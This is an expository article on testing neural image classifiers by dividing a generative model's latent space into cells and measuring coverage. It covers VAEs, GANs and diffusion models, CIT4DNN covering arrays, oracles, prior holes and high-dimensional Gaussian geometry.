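# Testing Neural Networks with Classes Drawn from the Latent Space of a Generative Model

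## Background: from a generative model to a set of test classes

Latent-space testing is a way of choosing test inputs for a neural network using a generative model, a second network that produces realistic inputs from lists of numbers. Each list is called a code, and the space of all codes is the model's latent space. Testers divide this space into regions, called latent cells, treat each cell as one class of tests, and report the share of cells that a test set reaches. Most published work concerns image classifiers. The main question about the method is what testers can conclude from the share of cells reached about the images a real camera will deliver.

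In software testing, a test class is a group of inputs that the tester expects a program to treat alike, so that a few members can stand in for the rest. Coverage is the share of classes that the tests include. For a tax calculator, the classes come from the requirements, such as income below the threshold, income in the first band, and a negative amount typed by mistake. An image network has no such requirements, because nobody can define a pedestrian in terms of pixels. Dola, Dwyer and Soffa (2023) point out in *Input Distribution Coverage* that classical input-based methods therefore have no requirements from which to derive classes. Methods based on program structure also fail, because a neural network runs the same computation for every image, whereas an ordinary program executes different branches for different inputs.

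Researchers have proposed substitutes that count the ranges of values individual neurons take, but unrealistic images can raise these counts. *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models* (2021) reports that, for one house-number classifier, the invalid images made by the tool DeepXplore covered 42.4% of the value ranges, while the valid ones covered 30.7%. Collecting more photographs is also difficult. Kang, Feldt and Yoo, who built the latent-space search tool SINVAD, observe that real images are expensive to gather and hard to sample at random.

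A tester also cannot divide pixel space into a grid, because the grid would have too many cells. Dola, Dwyer and Soffa use the example of dSprites, a collection of black-and-white pictures of simple shapes, 64 pixels by 64. Each picture has 4,096 dimensions, one per pixel, so even two values per pixel give 2^4096 possible pictures, nearly all of them meaningless speckle. Yet the pictures in dSprites vary in only five quantities: horizontal position, vertical position, size, rotation and shape. Under the manifold hypothesis, real data such as images and sounds also concentrate near a surface (a manifold) with far fewer dimensions than the space in which they are recorded. The hypothesis is true of dSprites by design, since its makers generated the pictures from those five quantities. For photographs of roads, nobody knows what the corresponding quantities are or how many there are. If the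 hypothesis holds for these photographs too, a tester can ignore almost all of pixel space and divide up the surface, using approximate coordinates from a generative model.

### Three families of generative model

The variational autoencoder, or VAE, is the family that most cell-based testing uses. Kingma and Welling (2013), in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*, joined two networks back to back. The encoder takes an image x and returns a small Gaussian cloud of codes, with a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each latent dimension. The decoder takes a code z and returns an image. The designers also fix a prior in advance, the distribution from which they will later draw codes. It is usually a standard Gaussian, with mean 0 and variance 1 in every dimension. Training adjusts both networks to maximise the following quantity, averaged over the training images:

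$$\mathcal{L}(x)=\mathbb{E}_{q(z|x)}\,\log p(x|z)\;-\;\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)\big)$$

Here q(z|x) is the encoder's cloud for x, p(z) is the prior, and p(x|z) is the decoder's distribution over images for the code z. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution lies from another and is zero only when they coincide. The first term is about reconstruction: draw a code from the cloud, decode it, compare the result with the original. For a Gaussian decoder, as *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) shows, it amounts to the squared pixel error with a minus sign. The second term is a charge on every cloud that departs from the prior. With Gaussian clouds the charge has a closed form:

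$$\mathrm{KL}=\tfrac12\sum_j\big(\mu_j^2+\sigma_j^2-1-\log\sigma_j^2\big)$$

A latent dimension in which every image has μ = 0 and σ = 1 adds no divergence penalty to the training loss, but carries no information about the image. Testers call it a noise dimension. Dola, Dwyer and Soffa trained a VAE on dSprites with six latent dimensions for five features, and the values in the sixth were almost indistinguishable from the prior, with a divergence of 0.0014.

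The two terms of the VAE's loss conflict. Accurate reconstruction requires the encoder's distributions for different inputs to be narrow and not overlap. The penalty is zero only if every distribution equals the prior, which would leave the decoder with no information about the input. *Machine Learning* (2025) notes that the balance a trained VAE reaches depends on the architecture, the prior and the permitted shape of the distributions.

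A generative adversarial network, or GAN, has no encoder. In the design of Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, a generator G turns a code drawn from the prior into an image, and a discriminator D estimates the probability that an image came from the training data. Training alternates between the two, improving D's estimates and then changing G so as to spoil them:

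$$\min_G\max_D\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{\mathrm{data}}}\log D(x)+\mathbb{E}_{z\sim p(z)}\log\big(1-D(G(z))\big)$$

Goodfellow and colleagues proved that the optimum is reached only when the generated images have exactly the same distribution as the data, at which point D can do no better than output ½ everywhere. The proof assumes unlimited capacity, but real generators are networks of limited size. For these, the paper cites good performance in practice rather than a guarantee. It also describes a typical failure, in which G maps many codes to the same image. Many latent cells would then contain the same test.

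Style-based GANs add a second candidate for the latent space. In *A Style-Based Generator Architecture for Generative Adversarial Networks*, Karras, Laine and Aila (2018) pass a code from the 512-dimensional input space Z through an eight-layer network into an intermediate space W of the same size, which then controls every layer of the generator. They argue that draws from Z have to reproduce the frequencies in the training data, so if a set of face photographs contains no long-haired men, the mapping from Z to features must curve until no part of Z produces that combination. W has no prescribed distribution, so training can undo much of this warping. A tester who divides Z into cells knows the probability of each cell but has to work with warped features. The features are closer to linear in W, but there is no formula for the probabilities. These generators also add separate per-pixel noise,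 so a code determines the face and the pose but not the exact placement of hairs.

Diffusion models generate images by removing noise. *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2020) starts with a fixed procedure that adds a little Gaussian noise to a training image at each of many steps, often a thousand, until only noise remains. A network trained to predict the added noise can then reverse the process, turning pure noise into a picture. The intermediate states have as many dimensions as the image, so the process does not compress it. The original version also adds fresh randomness at every reverse step. Song, Meng and Ermon (2020) removed this randomness in *Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models*, so the starting noise alone determines the picture and can serve as its code.

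Stable Diffusion and its relatives combine this with an autoencoder. *Diffusion Models* (2025) explains that the encoder first compresses the training images, the noising and denoising take place in the compressed space, and the decoder expands the final result. *Physically Based Rendering in the Latent Space* (2026) reports that this space has an eighth of the image's height and width, with 4 channels in Stable Diffusion 2.1 and 16 in Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX. A 512 by 512 pixel image therefore still becomes 16,384 or 65,536 numbers, far too many to divide into cells as one would with ten or thirty.

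Which part of such a model counts as its latent space is debatable. Schaerf (2025), in *The Evolving Nature of Latent Spaces*, tested the candidates. Almost any starting noise gives a sensible picture, but modest changes to the noise soon produce a quite different one, and the noise mainly affects composition. The text prompt has great influence, yet interpolating in its space between a dog and an astronomer riding a horse produced the interior of a room. The compressed image behaves more like a JPEG file that still has to be decoded. The remaining candidate is the network's inner layers, which hold a separate state at each step, made up of 512 × 8 × 8 numbers in the face model of *Discovering Interpretable Directions in the Semantic Latent Space of Diffusion Models* (2023). Schaerf judges the noise more harshly than Song and colleagues, who report meaningful interpolation between starting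 points. Part of the difference may be that the prompt determines much of the content in text-driven models.

### One test, from cell to verdict

*CIT4DNN* (Dola, McDaniel and colleagues, 2024) illustrates its method with a two-dimensional latent space cut at −0.67, 0 and 0.67 along each axis. The cuts divide each axis into four intervals with nearly equal probability under the prior, which gives sixteen cells. Suppose that the axes control the slant and the stroke thickness of a handwritten zero. The tester picks a cell, such as slant above 0.67 and thickness between −0.67 and 0, and draws a code inside it, such as (1.2, −0.3). The decoder turns the code into a picture of a slanting zero, and the classifier under test wrongly labels it "6".

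Testers need an oracle, a rule that decides whether the network's output is wrong. For an ordinary test photograph, they can compare the output with the label a person gave the photograph. A newly generated image has no such label, so they have to get one another way. In *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation*, Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues (2024) obtain the label differently for each type of generative model. With a VAE, they slightly alter the code of a real, labelled image and keep its label. With a GAN, they supply the desired class as an extra input, and with a diffusion model, they name it in the text prompt. In all three cases the label can be wrong. The image may not be a digit at all, which makes it invalid, or it may be a legible digit of another class, which means the generator has not preserved the label.

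A small experiment by Byun and Rayadurgam (2020), in *Manifold for Machine Learning Assurance*, shows how much this matters. They took a digit classifier with 99.15% accuracy and tested it on images from a VAE with 32 latent dimensions that took the class as an input. Collecting 1,000 apparent failures took 300,256 images and about six minutes. Manual inspection took another 28 minutes and left 663 failures; the other images were mislabelled or confusing even to people. That correction alone lowers the failure rate from 0.33% to 0.22%. Byun and Rayadurgam inspected only the failures, so they would have missed any false passes. For example, if the VAE drew a 9 when asked for a 4, and the classifier answered "4", the oracle would have recorded a pass.

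A talk at FSE (2025), a software engineering conference, described a method that needs fewer borrowed labels. It steers the generator to produce images that satisfy a stated precondition, then checks the network's output against the matching postcondition.

### Measuring tests and making them

A tester who already has a test set can send each image through the encoder and record the cell in which its code falls. The method of Dola, Dwyer and Soffa does this. It first uses a separate detector to discard images outside the training distribution, since a VAE's code for an unfamiliar kind of image means little, and then counts the combinations of intervals in which the remaining codes fall. The tests can still be real photographs labelled by people, because the generative model is used only to sort them into cells. The procedure needs an encoder, which a plain GAN lacks.

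CIT4DNN works in the opposite direction. It first lists the cells, then picks a code in each and decodes the codes into new tests, so full coverage of the cells follows by construction. The list depends only on the number of latent dimensions and how finely the tester divides them. A list for nine dimensions would serve handwritten digits as well as chest X-rays, and Dola, McDaniel and colleagues save a good deal of computation by reusing one list for different datasets. However, the score would be 100% even if the decoder produced blurs, because only the decoder connects the score to the images.

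Some latent-space methods don't divide the space into cells. SINVAD searches the space freely, and *Latent Anchor-Driven Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) moves from a given image towards examples of other classes, arguing that covering every combination spreads a limited number of tests too thinly. These methods may well find failures faster, but they don't show which parts of the space remain untested.

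### Four distributions

People reasoning about generated tests go wrong most easily when they confuse one distribution with another. Four distributions matter here, two of codes and two of images. The prior is the distribution of codes from which testers draw. The aggregate posterior, q(z) = (1/N) Σ q(z|xᵢ), is the average of the code distributions that the encoder produces for the N training images. The generator distribution is the distribution of images decoded from draws from the prior. The sensor distribution is the distribution of images that the installed camera delivers in its intended conditions of use.

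It might seem that the second term of the VAE objective makes the prior and the aggregate posterior equal. Bauer and Mnih (2018), in *Resampled Priors for Variational Autoencoders*, set out why it usually does not. Averaged over the training set, the term splits exactly into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)\big)=\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z)\,\|\,p(z)\big)+I(x;z)$$

The first part is this gap. The second, the mutual information, is how much a code reveals about its image, and it must be large for good reconstruction. Training reaches a compromise, and trained models usually keep some prior holes, which are regions that are likely under the prior but contain the codes of almost no training images. One remedy is to fit the prior to the codes after training. *Continuous Latent Diffusion Language Model* (2026) derives that, once the encoder and decoder are fixed, the best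 prior is the one closest to the aggregate posterior. But Bauer and Mnih note that a prior that fits perfectly essentially memorises the training set.

| Pair | Where a mismatch can enter |
|---|---|
| Prior and aggregate posterior | Training trades closeness to the prior against reconstruction |
| Prior and generator distribution | The decoder may send many codes to one image; a tester who draws equally from unequal cells no longer samples the prior |
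| Aggregate posterior and generator distribution | The decoder had practice only on codes of training images, and draws from the prior can fall elsewhere |
| Aggregate posterior and sensor distribution | The training images may differ from those in use, and the encoder discards detail |
| Prior and sensor distribution | The probability of a cell under the prior need not be the frequency of such scenes in use |
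| Generator and sensor distribution | All of the above, together with visible flaws in the generated images |

Testers can examine the first three pairs using the model and the training data, but the rest depend on how the images were collected. *TEASMA* (2023), in describing the coverage method of Dola, Dwyer and Soffa, takes the VAE's training set to be representative of the operational domain of any network trained on it. No property of the latent space can confirm that assumption. Suppose that all the training images come from dry roads in daylight. A generator that reproduced them perfectly would satisfy Goodfellow's theorem, and a test set could reach all its cells without containing any picture of snow at night. The tested network has usually learned from the same images, so it is likely to be weakest in the conditions that the generator cannot produce.

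## How latent cells are built and coverage is counted

The simplest way to measure coverage is to cut each latent dimension into intervals and count how many of the resulting boxes contain at least one test. Byun and Rayadurgam proposed this in 2020 with a small example, eight dimensions cut into three intervals each, which gives 3^8 = 6,561 cells. Byun, Rayadurgam and Heimdahl, in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks*, then defined the score formally as Manifold Combination Coverage. For a test set A, d latent dimensions and k intervals per dimension, it is

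$$\mathrm{MCC}(A)=\frac{\big|\{\rho(e(x)) : x\in A\}\big|}{k^d}$$

Here e(x) is the encoder's code for x, and ρ identifies the cell containing that code. Two tests in the same cell count only once toward coverage.

Byun and colleagues place the cuts so that each interval of a dimension holds the same number of training images. They use these cuts rather than the quantiles of the prior because a trained VAE's codes never match the prior exactly and its dimensions remain correlated. The cuts correct for the mismatch within each dimension, but not for correlation between dimensions. For example, if thick digits in the training set rarely slant left, the cell for thick, left-slanting digits will be almost empty but will still count in the denominator of the coverage fraction.

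In a two-dimensional example with ten intervals per dimension, Byun and colleagues encoded 45 handwritten digits, deliberately leaving out all 2s and 6s. The digits occupied 34 of the 100 cells, so coverage was 34%. A tester can decode a point from an empty cell to see what is missing. Some empty cells produced 2s and 6s, and one near the cells containing zeros produced a zero in a style that the test set lacked.

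Two dimensions are too few for most data, but the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Byun and colleagues used seven dimensions with five or six intervals per dimension, which gives 78,125 or 279,936 cells. They limited test sets to 10,000 images, so coverage could not exceed 12.8% or 3.6%. They advise finding the number of dimensions that gives the lowest VAE loss and then reducing it to fit the testing budget, though this makes the score less sensitive to fine detail.

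Dola, Dwyer and Soffa made four criticisms of the 2020 version:

- It includes noise dimensions. If the tester cuts at the prior's quantiles into 20 intervals, nearly all codes in a noise dimension lie close to zero and reach only the two middle intervals. One such dimension keeps coverage below about 10%.
- Its denominator includes infeasible cells, which lie where the prior has almost no probability.
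- It counts out-of-distribution images.
- It requires every full combination of intervals, which Dola, Dwyer and Soffa consider the most serious fault. For several of their datasets the number of cells is on the order of 10^81.

The data-based cuts of the later version change the first problem but don't solve it. In a noise dimension, those cuts cluster around zero and separate images by meaningless differences, so coverage comes out too high instead of too low. Byun and Rayadurgam had mentioned the remedy for the fourth problem, covering combinations of only t dimensions at a time, but had not developed it.

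### Input Distribution Coverage, step by step

Input Distribution Coverage, the measure that Dola, Dwyer and Soffa propose instead, begins with a filter for out-of-distribution images. The filter uses a score called likelihood regret, which compares an image's likelihood under a VAE before and after the encoder is trained further on that image alone. The extra training changes the likelihood much more for an unfamiliar image than for a familiar one. To set the threshold, the tester picks other datasets as examples of unfamiliar images. For dSprites, these were handwritten digits, Japanese characters, clothing, blank images and noise. These examples are so unlike dSprites that they give little indication of how the filter will treat near misses, such as a slightly malformed heart.

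The tester keeps only the mean from the encoder's output for each remaining image, then drops the noise dimensions, which are those with an average divergence from the prior below 0.01. Dola, Dwyer and Soffa chose this threshold by looking for gaps in the values across twelve VAEs, and they recommend repeating the analysis for new data. The number of dimensions kept depends heavily on the VAE. Of two 64-dimensional models of CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs of animals and vehicles, one kept 11 dimensions and the other 63. Dividing each dimension into 20 intervals and taking three dimensions at a time gives 1.32 million combinations for the first model and 318 million for the second.

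The tester then cuts each remaining dimension at the quantiles of the standard Gaussian, so that all intervals are equally probable under the prior. With 20 intervals, the outermost ones begin at ±1.645 and the two next to zero are each only 0.126 wide. Dola, Dwyer and Soffa note that the measure is accurate only if the aggregate posterior matches the prior. But even a perfect match would leave the intervals unevenly filled, because the method records only the mean of the Gaussian that the encoder produces for each input. By the law of total variance, the means in a dimension would then have variance 1 minus the average variance of those Gaussians, so they would gather towards zero. In one dimension of a VAE for clothing images, the codes were so concentrated that 9 of the 20 intervals were unreachable. The dimension still passed the noise test, so those intervals were counted and no test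 set could score 100%.

The tester also discards codes outside a density shell, which might hold 99.99% of the prior's probability, and counts combinations among the rest. A t-way combination consists of one interval in each of t dimensions. With d dimensions and k intervals there are

$$\binom{d}{t}\,k^t$$

of them. A combination is feasible if at least one point of the shell has its t coordinates in those intervals, whatever its other coordinates are. The t-way latent coverage is the number of combinations present in the test set divided by the number of feasible ones.

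Checking every combination for feasibility would be slow, so the algorithm uses symmetry. The prior is the same along every dimension, so the algorithm checks one set of t dimensions and multiplies the result by the number of such sets. The order of the intervals doesn't matter either, which reduces 1,000 checks to 220 for ten intervals and t = 3. A constraint solver carries out each check with the squares of the coordinates as unknowns, because a limit on distance from the origin then becomes a limit on their sum.

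This correction is tiny unless the tester targets a thin shell. For any given t dimensions, all combinations are equally probable under the prior, so if the shell holds 99.99% of the probability, at most 0.01% of the combinations can lie entirely outside it. Prior holes may leave many more combinations empty, and the shell does not help identify them.

Dola, Dwyer and Soffa work through an example with four test images and a network trained on dSprites. The filter removes one image, which is entirely black. The VAE has ten latent dimensions, five of which are noise. The other five are divided into four intervals each, which gives 20 one-way combinations, all feasible. The three remaining images could cover at most 15 of these, but they cover 11 because some images fall in the same intervals. The coverage score is therefore 11/20, or 55%.

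Two more images are enough to cover the nine missing intervals and raise the score to 100%. But five dimensions with four intervals each form 4^5 = 1,024 full cells, so Manifold Combination Coverage with the same cuts would be 0.3% for the three images and 0.5% for all five. The measures differ this much because one-way coverage requires only that each interval appear in some test, whatever the values in the other dimensions.

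For most of their experiments, Dola, Dwyer and Soffa chose t = 3 and 20 intervals. Two-way coverage had levelled off too early, and with 20 intervals no standard test set scored above 80%, which left room to measure improvements. These settings were sensible for comparing test sets, but they mean a score of 80% does not show that a fifth of the real variety is missing. The percentage can be interpreted only if t, the number of intervals, the shell and the VAE are known.

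### Generating tests from a covering array

CIT4DNN, by Dola, McDaniel and colleagues, uses the same cells to generate tests. Its main tool is the covering array, a table that software testers use for programs with many settings. Each column is a setting and each row is a test, and for any t columns, every combination of their values appears in at least one row. For two settings with ten values each, a one-way array (t = 1) needs ten rows and a two-way array (t = 2) needs all 100. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) describes two methods by other researchers that apply the idea to neural networks. DeepCT covers combinations of neuron activations in the tested network, and LV-CIT covers combinations of labels for pictures that show several things.

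In CIT4DNN's arrays, each column is a latent dimension and each entry is an interval. The intervals in a row define a cell, which must intersect the chosen density shell. The tester can choose the shell that holds the central 99% of the probability, or target rare inputs by excluding that central part. Rare codes lie either unusually close to the origin or unusually far from it, so the program builds one array for each group.

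A greedy algorithm fills in the rows, and it doesn't always find the smallest table. Dola, McDaniel and colleagues illustrate the method in two dimensions, with four intervals per axis and a thin outer shell. They list six rows, although four of them already contain every interval of both axes.

To turn a row into a test, the program draws each coordinate at random from its interval. The resulting code may miss a thin shell. One row of the illustration combines the interval from −0.67 to 0 with the interval from 0.67 to 3.25, and the shell lies between distances 2.898 and 3.255. If the drawn code falls short, the program notes the signs of the coordinates and looks for squares v₁ and v₂ that satisfy

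$$0<v_1\le 0.45,\qquad 0.45\le v_2\le 10.6,\qquad 8.4\le v_1+v_2\le 10.6$$

The solver returns 0.04 and 9. Taking square roots and restoring the signs gives the code (−0.2, 3), which lies in the shell. A solution always exists, because the array contains only rows that pass through the shell. But the solver does not choose randomly among the solutions, so the codes it moves no longer follow the prior within their cells.

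Dola, McDaniel and colleagues reuse one array for several datasets and also rearrange its columns to produce more tests. Any rearrangement is another valid array, because all dimensions have the same intervals and distance from the origin doesn't depend on the order of the coordinates. Nine columns allow up to 9! = 362,880 orders. The decoder turns the rearranged rows into visibly different images, so the new tests take almost no extra work. They don't raise the coverage score, since the first array had already reached 100%.

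CIT4DNN's oracle compares two networks trained on the same data and records a fault when they disagree. Networks that output an angle count as disagreeing only if their angles have opposite signs and differ by more than 5% of the output range. The oracle misses every error that the two networks share. It also records a fault when the networks disagree about an image that no person could classify.

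### What 100% coverage means

The VAE that Dola, McDaniel and colleagues trained on handwritten digits has nine useful dimensions. There are 84 ways to choose three of them, and with 20 intervals per dimension, each choice gives 20³ = 8,000 combinations, for a total of 672,000 three-way combinations. The next step is to remove the infeasible ones, but the shell with the central 99% has none, because even a combination of three outermost intervals requires a squared distance of only 3 × 1.645² ≈ 8.1, and the shell extends beyond 21.

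Each test contains 84 of these combinations, so at least 8,000 tests are necessary. CIT4DNN uses 14,658. Random sampling takes many more, because a random code has a 1 in 8,000 chance of containing any particular combination. The expected number of missing combinations drops below one after about 8,000 × ln 672,000 ≈ 107,000 draws, close to the 100,000 that Dola, McDaniel and colleagues needed in practice.

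The same 14,658 tests reach much less of the space when a tester considers more than three dimensions together:

| Dimensions taken together | Number of combinations | Largest share that 14,658 tests can contain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 180 | 100% |
| 2 | 14,400 | 100% |
| 3 | 672,000 | 100% |
| 4 | 20.16 million | 9.2% |
| 5 | 403.2 million | 0.46% |
| 9 (full cells) | 512 billion | 0.000003% |

The tests therefore cover fewer than 3 in 100 million of the 20⁹ full cells. A score of 100% means that, for every choice of three latent dimensions and one interval in each, the generator has decoded at least one code whose coordinates lie in those intervals. If a network fails whenever three coordinates lie in certain intervals, regardless of the other six, at least one test will trigger the failure. The tests will probably miss a failure that also requires a fourth coordinate to lie in a certain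 interval.

Even the guarantee for three dimensions holds only if the network fails on every code in the combination. A combination of intervals contains infinitely many codes, and a single test may represent all of them. The intervals don't depend on the images the decoder produces, so one cell may contain codes for both 4s and 9s, and a network may perform well on one part of the cell and badly on another. Unlike with a class drawn from requirements, the only reason to expect a latent cell's members to behave alike is that nearby codes tend to produce similar images.

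### Other ways to divide the space

A tester can prevent different digits from sharing a cell by using a generator that takes the class as a separate input, like the conditional VAE of Byun and Rayadurgam. Each cell then consists of a label and a region of latent space. With nine dimensions and ten digits, repeating the CIT4DNN array for every digit takes 146,580 tests. Adding the label to the array as a tenth column would take fewer tests. This adds only 36 × 400 × 10 = 144,000 combinations to the original 672,000, but a given combination of three intervals may then appear with only one digit.

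The tester can also cluster the codes of the training images and treat each group as a class, so the cells follow the data instead of a grid. This avoids most empty cells, but the groups may not correspond to what the decoder produces. In *Perfect Reconstruction Cannot Show Whether Two Codebooks on a VAE's Latent Space Agree*, Hayashi (2026) compared two ways of assigning a code to a group. One uses statistics from the encoder, and the other decodes the code and finds the most similar of several prototype outputs. For a VAE trained on handwritten digits, the two assignments agreed for 77.0% of codes from real images but only 52.5% of codes drawn from the prior. A tester who generates images from the prior and counts them by the encoder-based groups would therefore often count an image toward a group it does not resemble.

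Hayashi also proved that this problem cannot be detected from the usual training statistics. The proof uses a square divided into a K-by-K grid, in which a point's row is its encoder-based group and its column is its decoder-based group. In one model, all the data lie on the diagonal, so the two assignments always agree, while in the other, the data occupy one off-diagonal cell in each row and column, so the assignments never agree. Yet both models reconstruct every input perfectly, have the same loss on every example and use every group equally often. Hayashi proposes recording the full table of the two assignments.

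Interval cells need a similar check, because CIT4DNN counts a combination as covered once it chooses a latent code from that combination. The tester can encode each generated image and see whether the new code falls in the original cell. If it often doesn't, coverage computed from the chosen codes will differ from coverage computed by encoding the images.

A vector-quantised VAE (VQ-VAE) has built-in cells. In the design from *Neural Discrete Representation Learning* (2017), the model learns a codebook of K vectors and replaces the encoder's output with the nearest one. The decoder receives only that vector, so it works with the same cells as the encoder. *Lost and Found in Translation* (2026) reports that in a VQ-VAE with ten codes, the encoder and decoder agreed on all 10,000 images of a handwritten-digit test set.

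Ten cells are too few for a useful list of tests, and models of larger images use a grid of codes per image. A grid of 8 by 8 positions with 512 possible codes each would allow about 10^173 combinations. The tester would again have to use only small combinations, but without a simple prior that gives the probability of each one. Toolmakers have used these models to create new images instead. *Generating Realistic, Diverse, and Fault-Revealing Inputs with Latent Space Interpolation* (2025), for example, describes a tool that interpolates between codes in a VQ-VAE's latent space.

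### Why the noise code of a diffusion model resists interval cells

Maryam and colleagues compared GANs with 100 to 128 latent dimensions, VAEs with 400 to 1,024, and a version of Stable Diffusion with 16,384. If each dimension is divided into 20 intervals, the Stable Diffusion latent space has about 5.9 × 10^15 three-way combinations of intervals. A table with one bit for each combination would need more than 700 terabytes.

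By the same calculation as for the digits, about 290,000 random draws would cover nearly all of these combinations. Maryam and colleagues measured a little under two seconds per image for their largest images, so this would take six or seven days on one graphics card. About 10,000 draws would cover nearly all two-way combinations.

The score would be useless, however, because any random sample of that size would reach almost 100%. A tester could generate every image from the prompt "a teddy bear" and get the same score as with a thousand different prompts. Each coordinate is the noise value at one of 64 by 64 positions in one of four channels, and an interval of these values does not correspond to any feature of the picture.

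In a VAE, the tester can drop the dimensions that training left unused. This doesn't work for the diffusion code, because every coordinate of the starting noise is standard Gaussian by design, so divergence from the prior can't identify the useful ones. Using the network's inner layers doesn't help either, because their state at each denoising step is even larger. *Reflections on Disentanglement and the Latent Space* (2024) gives the usual size of that state as 1280 × 8 × 8 = 81,920 dimensions.

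One way around the problem is to define the cells in words. In *Identification of Systematic Errors of Image Classifiers on Rare Subgroups* (2023), Metzen, Hutmacher and colleagues ask domain experts to list the relevant properties and their possible values. A covering array selects combinations of values, a template turns each combination into a prompt, and a text-to-image model generates several images for each prompt. People can understand what these cells mean, but the list contains only what the experts thought of, and some images will not match their prompts. Metzen and colleagues reduce the effect of mismatched images by taking the median score in each cell instead of the mean. With five properties and Stable Diffusion 2.1, *Efficient Exploration of Image Classifier Failures with Bayesian Optimization and Text-to-Image Models* (2024) found that combinatorial selection was not much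 better than random selection at finding failures.

More recent work does not use cells. Weissl, Riccio and colleagues (2026), in *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation*, argue that changing the prompt or the noise gives testers too little control over the image. Their tool, HyNeA, attaches a small trainable network to a diffusion model whose weights stay fixed. It generates an image from random noise, runs the tested network on it, and adjusts the attached network until the image causes the desired failure. It repeats this adjustment for every test, so it needs no examples of similar failures. Weissl and colleagues report that HyNeA finds more relevant failures than earlier generators in a comparable running time. But like other searches without cells, it does not show which kinds of image remain untested.

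## What the mathematics of high-dimensional Gaussians implies for sampling

Interval cells take their boundaries and probabilities from a standard Gaussian prior. In one dimension, this prior is a bell curve with most values near zero. In a hundred dimensions, each coordinate still follows the bell curve, but almost no code lies near the origin.

The squared length of a code is the sum of its d squared coordinates. Each squared coordinate averages 1 and has variance 2, so the sum averages d and has variance 2d. The length itself follows the chi distribution, whose density at distance r from the origin is proportional to

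$$r^{\,d-1}\,e^{-r^2/2}$$

The exponential is the bell curve, which is highest at the origin. The other factor, r^(d−1), is proportional to the volume of a thin layer at distance r. In 100 dimensions, a layer at distance 10 has 2^99 times the volume of an equally thin layer at distance 5, while the bell curve is lower there by a factor of e^37.5. A code is therefore about 30 trillion times as likely to lie close to distance 10 as close to distance 5. The average distance from the origin is close to √d, and the standard deviation stays near 0.7 as d grows. In 100 dimensions, distances are therefore about 10 ± 0.7, and 99% of codes lie between 8.2 and 11.8.

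The shell is thick in low-dimensional latent spaces. Dola, Dwyer and Soffa calculate that in five dimensions the density shell containing 99.99% of the probability extends from radius 0.25 to radius 5.22, which is almost a solid ball.

### Blending two codes

Some test generators blend the codes of two images to make a third. The obvious blend is the midpoint, but the midpoint of two independent codes usually lies well inside the shell. Each of its coordinates is the average of two independent values and has variance ½, so the midpoint's length is about √(d/2). Geometrically, this happens because random directions in many dimensions are nearly perpendicular. *Aligning Latent Geometry for Spherical Flow Matching in Image Generation* (2026) notes that the cosine of the angle between them is typically of the order of 1/√d.

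| Latent dimensions | Length of a random code | Length of a midpoint | Standard deviations below average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 2.9 ± 0.7 | 2.1 | 1.2 |
| 100 | 10.0 ± 0.7 | 7.1 | 4.1 |
| 16,384 | 128.0 ± 0.7 | 90.5 | 53 |

In nine dimensions, about one random code in ten is as short as a typical midpoint, so blending does little harm. In 100 dimensions, fewer than one in 100,000 is. White (2016), in *Sampling Generative Networks*, recommended following an arc instead of a straight line. For codes a and b at an angle θ, spherical interpolation gives

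$$\mathrm{slerp}(a,b;s)=\frac{\sin((1-s)\theta)}{\sin\theta}\,a+\frac{\sin(s\theta)}{\sin\theta}\,b$$

where s runs from 0 to 1. If the codes are perpendicular, the halfway point is (a + b)/√2, which has the same length as they do.

White's evidence is a set of example images, which look weak at the middle of the straight path but not at the middle of the arc. The geometry may not be the whole explanation. *Image Interpolation with Score-based Riemannian Metrics of Diffusion Models* (2025) points out that the formula assumes normally distributed codes. A diffusion model has such codes only after adding a lot of noise, yet the arc typically works better at moderate noise levels.

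### Why codes inside the shell can still decode badly

A code in the shell is likely under the prior but can still fall in a prior hole, where the decoder has had almost no training. *Diagnosing and Enhancing VAE Models* (Dai and Wipf, 2019) shows why longer training need not close these holes.

Suppose that images have D pixels and that the real ones form a surface of r dimensions. The decoder's output has a noise variance γ, which training can adjust. As reconstruction improves γ shrinks, and near the optimum the VAE's loss (the training objective with its sign reversed) behaves like

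$$\tfrac12\,(D-r)\log\gamma+\text{bounded terms}$$

For dSprites, where D = 4,096 and r = 5, each halving of γ lowers the loss by about 1,400. A mismatch between the aggregate posterior and the prior affects only the bounded terms, so even a tiny improvement in reconstruction can outweigh it. A VAE can therefore reach the best possible loss with the right surface but the wrong distribution on it. Dai and Wipf compare this to principal component analysis, which finds the plane on which data lie but not how they are distributed across it. The optimum guarantees the right distribution only if r = D.

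This result applies to ideal networks, and many practical VAEs fix γ near 1, which tends to blur the images instead. But *Characterizing and Avoiding Problematic Global Optima of Variational Autoencoders* (2020) also finds the mismatch at global optima, so it can occur even when training succeeds.

*Distribution Matching Variational AutoEncoder* (2025) traces the mismatch to the KL penalty, which acts on each image's distribution of codes separately and puts no explicit constraint on the average of these distributions. With a powerful decoder, the encoder can then place different images in isolated regions of the latent space.

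Dai and Wipf propose a two-stage remedy. They train a VAE as usual, encode the training images, and then train a second, much smaller VAE on the resulting codes. To generate an image, they draw u from a Gaussian, use the second decoder to turn u into a code z, and use the first decoder to turn z into an image. The second VAE works well because the codes fill their whole space (the case r = D). Training both stages together gave no benefit.

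They measured the results with the Fréchet Inception distance (FID), which compares feature statistics of generated and real images. A lower FID means a closer match. Averaged over ten runs, the second stage reduced the FID from 54.5 to 12.6 for handwritten digits and from 60.5 to 44.4 for celebrity faces, but only from 76.7 to 72.9 for CIFAR-10.

*Balancing reconstruction error and Kullback-Leibler divergence in Variational Autoencoders* (Asperti and Trentin, 2020) reports scores that help separate the decoder's faults from those of the codes. On CIFAR-10, the same decoder scored 53.8 on codes of real images, 80.2 on codes from the prior and 69.8 on codes from a second stage. Much of the gap between 53.8 and 80.2 therefore comes from where the codes lie, and the second stage closed about two-fifths of that gap.

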